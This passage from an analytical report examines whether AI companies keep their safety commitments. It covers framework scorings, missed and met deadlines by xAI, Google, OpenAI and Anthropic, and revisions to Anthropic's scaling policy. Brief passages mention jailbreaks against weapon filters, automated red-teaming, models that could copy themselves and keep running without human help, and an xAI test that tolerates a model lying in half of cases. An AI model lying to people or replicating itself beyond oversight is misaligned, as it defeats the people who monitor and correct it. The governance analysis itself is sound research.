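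Knowing about a real case may have mattered more than reading the code. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to agree (p = 0.013). The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, though, and students who follow the news may also be more careful. Those who had refused may also have been more inclined to cite the scandal as a reason.

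### Rigid contracts and if-then plans

Research on contracts gives better support to exact promises. In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder had buyers choose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one that let the buyer set the price later within a range. The seller could then deliver normal quality or, at a small cost to himself, slightly worse quality. Sellers cut quality much more often under flexible contracts, and many buyers chose rigid ones despite the risk of losing the trade if the seller's costs turned out to be high. Standard economic theory favors the flexible contract because it avoids that risk.

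The researchers' explanation is that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A seller who has agreed to a range hopes for a price near the top and retaliates when the buyer picks one near the bottom. A vague safety commitment could cause the same problem. Employees and regulators may expect the strict reading while managers feel entitled to the lenient one, and both will think they are keeping to the agreement. However, the experiment is not evidence for long documents, because the rigid contract was very short and stated only a single price.

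If-then plans have an even better record. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of plans with the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". People who made such plans scored an average of 0.65 standard deviations higher on goal achievement than people who had only the goal, which is a medium to large effect. The plans are usually only a sentence long.

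The resemblance between these plans and the if-then commitments in safety frameworks is partly superficial. The plans mainly help people who want to do something but forget, get distracted or miss the right moment. A company whose model reaches a threshold remembers its promise to add safeguards but may have decided that they are too expensive, and an if-then plan does little to change that decision. The evidence is more relevant to routine duties, such as the capability tests that Anthropic finished three days late. A written trigger and a named person responsible could plausibly help with those.

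### From individuals to companies

In nearly all of these experiments, participants lacked an AI company's ability to rewrite the rule. Lease accounting shows why this matters. Hunter and colleagues cite research showing that after an American standard first required companies to put capital leases on their balance sheets, companies that had used many of them moved substantially to operating leases. These companies could redesign their transactions but not the standard. In 2016, the American and international standard setters both issued replacements for the lease standards used in these experiments. If each company had written its own lease standard, it could have moved the 75% line instead of changing its leases.

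Companies also make decisions in groups, which could make a detailed rule more useful than the experiments suggest. An engineer who objects to a release can point to a specific clause instead of having to win an argument about what a principle means. None of the experiments tested this, because each participant decided alone. Groups could also weaken a rule, because they spread responsibility and because managers who want a particular result can choose who applies it.

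The experiments also involve lower stakes than a company's major safety decisions. A chief financial officer in a hypothetical lease case loses nothing by choosing the cautious answer, and a student who resists cheating gives up only a small chance of a small prize. The results therefore apply best to the many minor decisions that staff make under a safety policy, where complying requires little sacrifice. A more direct test of major decisions would have groups write their own threshold, pay them for work that brings them close to it, and then let them vote on whether to keep it.

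## Scoring the documents and scoring the companies

Experiments show how individuals apply a rule that somebody else wrote. To learn about companies, researchers have graded them. Some grade the text of a safety framework for how much it covers and how definite it is, and others grade what a company has visibly done. If detailed frameworks constrain behavior, companies with better texts should generally behave better. But finding that pattern wouldn't prove that the frameworks are the cause, since cautious leaders may be responsible for both the text and the conduct.

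### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks cover similar ground. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has nine headings, including when to test models, who oversees compliance, and how the company will update the policy. METR also notes substantial differences. NVIDIA and Cohere, for example, emphasize the risks of particular uses and don't focus only on catastrophes. Shared headings also don't show whether a company sets a date for testing or only mentions it.

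SaferAI, a research non-profit that specializes in risk management, tried to measure that difference. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the topic and 100% if it addresses it to the highest standard. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

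The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company passed 50% in any of the four areas. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so the differences between companies and criteria are more informative than the overall level.

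The highest individual scores were in governance, where Anthropic scored 49% and the median company scored 20%. A framework combining the best governance provisions from all twelve companies would score 75%. SaferAI judged risk analysis and evaluation to be the weakest area. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% there, and the best provisions combined would score only 39%.

That weakness matters a lot for specificity because this area includes the thresholds. Eight companies scored 10% or less for stating capability thresholds in numbers. They typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to an attacker would count as meaningful. OpenAI did better with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for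 several months. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards. SaferAI's example of such a target is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The problem with OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is therefore common across the industry.

A framework can be much more specific on some topics than on others. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10% overall but 90% for the frequency of its tests, because it committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Amazon scored 18% overall but 74% for describing how it keeps models secure, the highest score of any company on that criterion. It wrote nearly three pages on security and named particular encryption standards. Amazon scored at most 25% for its policy on halting development when safeguards fall short.

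SaferAI concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. This finding is about the documents, and SaferAI says companies may not follow them. It cites xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

The scores also measure strictness poorly. A company that defines a threshold clearly but sets it far too high gets full credit for the definition. Longer documents have more chances to satisfy some of the 65 criteria, so a high score may partly reflect length. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, since it helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

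### What companies did about the White House commitments

Fewer researchers have scored conduct against particular promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on each. The companies were the original seven signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed each company's main model as of the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

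The average score was 52%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The commitment with the lowest average score, 17%, was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment.

All 16 companies had agreed to essentially the same text, so differences between the companies must explain why their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten about 40%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged less than 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of the 69% reflects things those companies would have done anyway.

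A company received a point only if the researchers found public evidence for it. This rule makes sense for a study of accountability, but it is harsh on security, where companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. A company with excellent but undisclosed protections would get zero on security. The researchers acknowledge this problem but note that at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

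Other scoring choices were generous. A company that made no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them, which accounts for four of Anthropic's 24 points. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have 20 points out of 26, or 77% instead of 80%. The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

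### Did companies keep the more specific commitments better?

The eight commitments vary in specificity, so the study allows a rough test of its effect. The table sorts them by their wording. A commitment is "concrete" if it names a product, measure or publication whose existence someone could check, at least with access to the company.

| Commitment | What companies agreed to | Wording | Average score |
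|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and build tools to detect them | Concrete | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests | Concrete | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children, empower safety teams | General | 55% |
| Information sharing | Work toward sharing information on risks, and join a forum for it | General | 53% |
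| Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find listed dangers | Concrete | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support useful research, education and public understanding | General | 35% |
| Reports by third parties | Offer rewards to people who find weaknesses | Concrete | 34% |
| Model weight security | Limit access, detect insider threats, use a secure environment | Concrete | 17% |

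The 17% average for security comes from the published version of the study. The other averages come from a preprint, which gave 23% for security because it credited Palantir with all three measures.

The five concrete commitments average 48%, and so do the three general ones. The sorting involves some judgment. Information sharing is counted as general, but joining a forum is a fairly concrete act, and moving it would change the averages to 49% for concrete commitments and 45% for general ones. On these numbers, companies kept the concrete commitments no better than the general ones, but eight commitments are far too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

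The scoring may also hide an advantage for specific wording. When a commitment was very vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps that met a minimum standard. Almost any large company has done something for privacy, but few have a program for detecting insider threats. Companies could therefore have done more to satisfy the concrete commitments even where the scores are equal. Concrete commitments are probably also stricter, and the study cannot control for strictness.

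Small decisions about what to count also affect the scores. The commitment on third-party reports has two indicators, one for setting up bounties, contests or prizes and one for including AI in an existing reward program for security flaws. Eight companies had at least one and three had both. If either indicator were enough for full credit, the average score would rise from 34% to 50%, higher than the averages for all but four of the commitments.

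How easily outsiders can see compliance seems to predict a commitment's score better than its wording does. The two commitments with the highest average scores are watermarking content and publishing reports, and both produce something the public can check. Watermarking averages 84% even when companies with no audio or image models are excluded. Security, which is the hardest to observe, has the lowest average. This could mean that companies neglect what nobody can see, as the theory of reputation predicts, or only that researchers couldn't see what companies had done. We can't tell which from these scores, because a company that disclosed nothing was scored as having failed.

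Commercial interest probably explains some of the easiest points. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about their models with the government.

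Vague wording most clearly affected the scoring. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (24%), and they name ambiguity in the commitments as a central reason. They had the text, a detailed rubric and the same company documents, so ordinary readers would disagree more often. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show completion.

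### An index that grades both

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has separate grades for companies' frameworks and for parts of their conduct. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, up to June 3. It asked seven outside experts to assign letter grades in six areas. Each reviewer graded only the areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

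Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, and some had made their conduct depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

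Anthropic's grade for its framework nevertheless rose from C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), to B- in July. Between the two editions, Anthropic published the version of its policy that gave up the unilateral pause. Reviewers in July praised the policy's detailed definitions and thresholds, the named officer responsible for it, and its provisions for outside review. A framework can evidently become less strict on its most demanding commitment and still get a better grade. The increase itself shouldn't be given much weight, because it was a single step and the panel had gained a member. Google DeepMind, which reviewers also criticized for abandoning its pause commitments, fell from C+ to C.

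The index warrants some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let anyone download their models, since customers can add their own safety controls. Some indicators also reward cooperation or agreement with campaigners. The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine didn't, and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That grade is therefore a poor measure of whether companies keep their own promises.

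The index is more useful where it separates a policy from the record of applying it. Its indicators for whistleblowing (employees reporting wrongdoing or danger) cover both the quality of a company's policy and its treatment of people who have spoken up. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. The gap was widest at Meta, which had a reasonable policy on paper but had actively enforced an agreement forbidding criticism of the company. Some of the evidence is allegation, and whistleblowing is only one subject, but in this area a decent written policy existed alongside conduct it should have discouraged.

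### Do companies with better frameworks behave better?

Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's study of frameworks and the White House study.

| Company | Framework score (SaferAI) | Conduct score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
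| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two scores are strongly correlated, at 0.85 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), mostly because of the companies at the top and bottom. Among Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the correlation is about zero.

Wang and colleagues assessed models from the end of 2024, but the versions of the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that SaferAI scored date from the spring of 2025, so they can't have caused the conduct assessed. Earlier versions might have, but it seems at least as likely that companies with more money and more concern about safety did well on both assessments.

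The conduct scores also partly measure documents. Anthropic was one of the few companies to get a point for detecting insider threats, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a program for doing so. Nobody outside the company checked how well the program worked. A company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in both columns of the table, and some of the correlation must come from that.

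The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a second comparison with fewer timing problems. Its "risk assessment" grade covers the tests companies actually ran, and its "current harms" grade covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.

| Company | Has a published framework | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | B- |
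| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

With the letters converted to grade points, the framework grade correlates at 0.95 with the risk assessment grade and at 0.70 with the current harms grade. That is roughly what we would expect if frameworks constrain behavior. They mostly require companies to test for catastrophic risks, so they should affect testing more than, say, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm.

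The first correlation is still less impressive than it looks. The same panel graded both areas, and a reviewer who admires a company's framework may grade its tests more generously. The grades also rely heavily on what companies publish. Of the nine companies, the four without a framework all got an F for risk assessment, which could simply reflect how little they disclose. The comparison also doesn't independently support SaferAI's results, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its framework grades.

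Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published safety frameworks, yet both scored better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have. This suggests that decent conduct doesn't require a framework. The institute attributes the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China, so some of their conduct may be due more to law than to any promise. xAI's F is due in large part to reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors and to undress people in photographs, a danger that frameworks for catastrophic risk don't address.

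Meta's ranking also depends on what the scorer counts. SaferAI put Meta's framework one point ahead of Google DeepMind's, because Meta described its threat scenarios more explicitly and Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Following the same companies over time would be a better test, since it would remove fixed differences between them, such as how much their founders worry about risk. The two editions of the index allow a crude version of this test with eight companies. Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba Cloud improved their framework grades between December and July. Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud also improved on current harms, but Meta got worse. The framework grades of OpenAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek didn't change, and as in the first group, two of the three improved on current harms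 and one got worse. The framework grades of Google DeepMind and xAI fell, but their grades for current harms didn't change.

This comparison shows no sign that a better framework leads to better conduct, but it is so small that it would have little chance of detecting such an effect. Seven months may also be too short for a new policy to change what a company releases. The institute had also added indicators for major incidents and military use to the current harms grade, so some grades may have changed because reviewers were considering different evidence.

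## Promises with dates, kept and missed

Dated promises are a good way to test whether exact wording makes companies follow through, because almost anyone can check whether a document appeared by a certain day, whereas grading a company's overall conduct takes many judgment calls. If exact wording works, companies should meet most of their deadlines, or at least miss them only slightly.

### The Seoul deadline

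In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the deadline required nothing new of them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear to have published theirs in time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft on the day of the deadline. As late as December 2025, the published policies in METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included none from the other six signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR listed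 both separately. Of the four companies that joined after Seoul, Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

Thirteen of the original signatories therefore started without a framework. Six of them finished one on time, and only xAI finished one late. The rest seem to have given up on the promise once the deadline passed.

Some evidence suggests that the deadline made companies act. The documents that METR (2025) listed a month later include a Cohere framework dated February 2025 and an Amazon file whose name ends in "final-2-9", presumably February 9, the day before the summit. The deadline was tied to the summit rather than to the companies' own plans, so it is unlikely that several of them were ready that week by coincidence.

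The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded all sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. It found that ten companies had not fulfilled the whole commitment, including Meta, which had published on time. Bad grades and bad publicity seem to have been the only penalties.

### xAI's three months

In its February draft, xAI (2025) wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The draft needed revision because it applied only to models that xAI had not started developing, and its limits on test scores were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)".

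xAI's three-month deadline for its final framework was May 10. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported on May 13 that the Midas Project had noticed the missed deadline. xAI had repeated the promise in a second draft dated February 20, which could be read as extending the deadline to May 20, but it missed that date too. In July it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The final framework is dated August 20, 102 days after the original deadline. xAI seems to have given no public explanation for the delay.

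The extra time did not make the framework stricter overall. The draft had suggested maximum scores on six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills in biology and hacking. In the final version, xAI kept most of the tests but set no maximum for any of them. It added one limit, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. It also kept the draft's example figure for honesty, which allows a model to lie in up to half the cases on a test that pressures it to lie. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

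Some of the wording also became weaker. In the draft, xAI said it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. In the final version, xAI said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. Other parts became firmer. The framework now covered xAI's current models, and xAI said it had put its security standards in place, not just that it intended to. xAI dated its next framework December 31, 2025, the day before a California law on such documents took effect.

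### Gemini 2.5 Pro and promises without a date

Google's delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful comparison because Google had promised a report without saying when it would publish it. At the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish safety reports for all major new models more powerful than the existing ones. In Seoul, it again agreed to publicly report its models' capabilities and limitations.

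Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune that one was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, the head of product for Gemini said Google considered the model an "experimental" release, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI.

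Twenty-two days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, on April 16, Google published a short model card describing the model and its safety tests. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The technical report came in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Both sides have a case on timing. Most people would expect a safety report to come out with the model, since it is meant to warn them of risks before they use it, but Google had never said when it would publish.

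The lawmakers had a stronger case on a different promise. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain how, if at all, governments help assess their models' risks. In April, Fortune asked Google whether British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. It confirmed the British institute's involvement in its August statement, five months after the release.

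The lawmakers asked Google to publish future reports on a set timeline and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. The definition matters as much as the timeline, because without it Google could argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and said the model was "not a frontier model".

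### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, but left unclear how it would divide the computing power over that period. According to Quartz, one person familiar with the team said the promise could have meant 20% each year for four years or 5% each year, a fourfold difference. OpenAI also did not disclose how much computing power it had secured, so outsiders could not calculate either amount.

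*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team never received the computing power it was promised, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. In May 2024, less than a year into the team's four-year project, OpenAI disbanded it after both team leaders resigned. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

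A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure doesn't show exactly how far OpenAI fell short, because its total computing power was growing. If the total had doubled since the announcement, for instance, 2% of it would equal 4% of what OpenAI had in July 2023, which would be a small fraction of the promise on the strict reading but nearly enough on the lenient one.

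The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI could still say that alignment research elsewhere in the company counts toward the pledge. The pledge had a distant end date and no interim targets, a weakness it shares with many corporate climate pledges. The team's own members were best placed to notice a shortfall early, but its leaders left within the first year.

### Anthropic's early deadlines

Anthropic's original policy set much shorter deadlines. In 2024, the company finished one round of tests three days late, overrunning the three-month interval by only about 3%.

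Anthropic, which numbers its sets of safeguards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs), had also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. A deadline tied to an event has an advantage over a calendar date because it arrives sooner if AI progresses faster. But Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, about seven months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come grouped into levels, so defining a whole level at once would add needless complexity.

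Anthropic also appears to have kept to its schedule of publishing a risk report every three to six months, with the first in February 2026 and another in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi wrote that he had been skeptical of these reports, but that the August one contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

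Anthropic publishes its other dated plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 when it gave up some firmer promises. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that these plans are "public goals", not commitments. Anthropic says the goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it "simply can't execute". It keeps a dated log of changes and archives the original wording, which makes the Roadmap unusually easy to check.

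The clearest success is a goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Previous goals* sets out the company's aim to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who get past the filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027, because this was a research problem, but it finished 87 days early, on October 6, 2026. It compared an automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

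Anthropic judged this result itself, and the reported tests were slightly narrower than the goal. They used only the filters for biological weapons, while the goal also covered chemical weapons. But the margin was large, and Anthropic had stated the standard for success eight months earlier.

Anthropic was less successful with a plan to simulate its work on isolated networks under extreme security. The first phase, due on May 15, was an inventory of the necessary components with estimated costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, the company postponed this phase to September 30 and moved the staff and resources to more general security improvements, which it expected to do more good. In October, it said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

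Anthropic also loosened its goal of training Claude in line with its constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic had said it would update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, which made the deadline later, and called the change a clarification. When it retired the goal in October, it acknowledged that it had tested its arguments for Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

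Anthropic added two policy goals at the same time. By December 15, 2026, it is to publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By January 15, 2027, it is to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. The second goal is exact but very easy to meet. Three harder goals, on security, automated investigation of attacks and monitoring of internal AI development, are due in January and July 2027.

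### Did the dates help?

The table lists all of these promises, including Google's, which had no deadline.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework | February 10, 2025 | Of the original sixteen, nine apparently on time, one in draft, six not by December 2025 |
| xAI: publish an updated framework | May 10, 2025 | August 20, 2025 |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date | Short card 22 days after release, longer report in late June |
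| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | July 2027 | Reportedly far short when the team was disbanded in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: test models | Every three months | One round three days late in 2024, interval then doubled |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped in October 2024 |
| Anthropic: publish risk reports | Every three to six months | February and August 2026, apparently on time |
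| Roadmap: start one to three security projects | April 1, 2026 | Done by April 2 |
| Roadmap: report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Done March 29 |
| Roadmap: set a follow-up goal or decline to | May 11, 2026 | Declined May 5 |
| Roadmap: first phase of isolated networks | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then broadly done |
| Roadmap: proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Done by July 8 |
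| Roadmap: prototype for verifying model outputs | September 30, 2026 | Done September 30 |
| Roadmap: train Claude in line with its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Mostly done, retired October 19 |
| Roadmap: automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Done October 6, 2026 |

This table can't give a general completion rate because missed deadlines get more coverage than kept ones. xAI's missed deadline is well known because journalists and watchdogs wrote about it, but few people outside Anthropic have reason to notice that it finished a report on data retention three days early. The fairest figures come from the Seoul deadline and the Roadmap, where both successes and failures are visible. Six of the thirteen companies that needed a new framework for Seoul published one on time. Anthropic finished six of its eight Roadmap items by the original date or within about a week of it.

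Anthropic's better record does not show that its dates worked better, because it chose both the goals and the dates, and had said it was highly confident of completing the two goals due in April. It also grades its own results. The Seoul companies had to meet a date that suited the summit, and several of them had probably done little work on catastrophic risks before.

Deadlines probably made companies somewhat more likely to finish work they were willing to do but might have put off. The best evidence is the rush of frameworks just before the Paris summit. Anthropic similarly hopes that public goals will get many departments to cooperate, and it declined to set another goal, on data retention, partly because other internal processes would provide enough pressure. The red-teaming goal is weaker evidence, since a company that finished 87 days early was probably not hurrying to meet the deadline.

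A deadline had much less effect when a company was unwilling to meet it or changed its priorities. Six Seoul signatories ignored their deadlines, and Anthropic could postpone its network project by editing a web page. Google moved its deadline for removing tracking cookies from Chrome several times.

The dates clearly made failure more visible. Within three days of xAI's deadline, reporters could state that the company was late, while Google and its critics were still arguing five months after Gemini's release about whether Google had broken a promise. It is even harder to show that a company has broken a vaguer promise. In Transformer's 2024 news report *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman called the pledge to reward people who report weaknesses extremely vague. Even a program that excluded many problems with AI models arguably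 complied with it.

None of the promises that companies kept on time seems to have required them to hold back a product. xAI came closest to having to choose between finishing its framework and releasing a model. It released Grok 4 while the framework was overdue and published the framework six weeks later.

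## How the frameworks were revised as their thresholds came near

The promises that companies kept on time seldom interfered with a product. The pause commitment, the required level of security, and the thresholds that trigger both could interfere with one. These clauses are central to the safety frameworks, and companies can rewrite all of them. The cost model predicts that companies will do so shortly before compliance gets expensive, and that most of the changes will weaken the requirements.

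Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best framework to examine because the company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026 and publishes a log of the changes. A revision can make a clause stricter, looser or only clearer. Anthropic's own labels don't always show which, because the company has listed at least one dropped requirement as a clarification.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

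Anthropic's original policy combined a strict commitment to pause with a narrow exception. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pause commitment but greatly widened the escape clause, which previously could be triggered only by something like a rogue state. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The company reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total danger. In return, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

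Anthropic also changed what would trigger the safeguards. In the first version, a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3. It also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

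The testing rules became less exact. Originally, Anthropic had to spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out its best performance, and to leave a sixfold safety margin between the model and the threshold. The rewrite replaced these figures with a general duty to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to make "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect the results. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This last change is stricter in one respect, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but an outsider can check a fixed test more easily than an argument.

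Some of these changes followed lapses. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported two problems besides the late tests and the replaced autonomy tests. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and some tests left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic responded to the first problem by dropping the margin, just as it had responded to the late tests by doubling the interval. It responded to the second by tracking such gaps systematically. One of the two general lessons it drew was that the policy needed more flexibility.

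Anthropic had a fair reason for dropping the margin, since nobody could yet reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold. The company could have replaced it with a cruder number that was easier to measure, but it chose wording that made a violation very hard to prove.

The rewrite also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 security controls with descriptions of the outcome they should achieve. Anthropic removed a promise to protect its existing models, which were at ASL-2, against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. It argued that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection. The argument is reasonable, but the change appears in the log under a heading that begins with "Clarified". Anthropic also used the rewrite to drop its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, but this appears in the log only under version 2.1,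 more than five months later.

Most of the changes that made version 2.0 stricter were procedural. Anthropic introduced written reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards, internal critiques of those reports, and a requirement to get input from outside experts.

### Security and AI research in 2025

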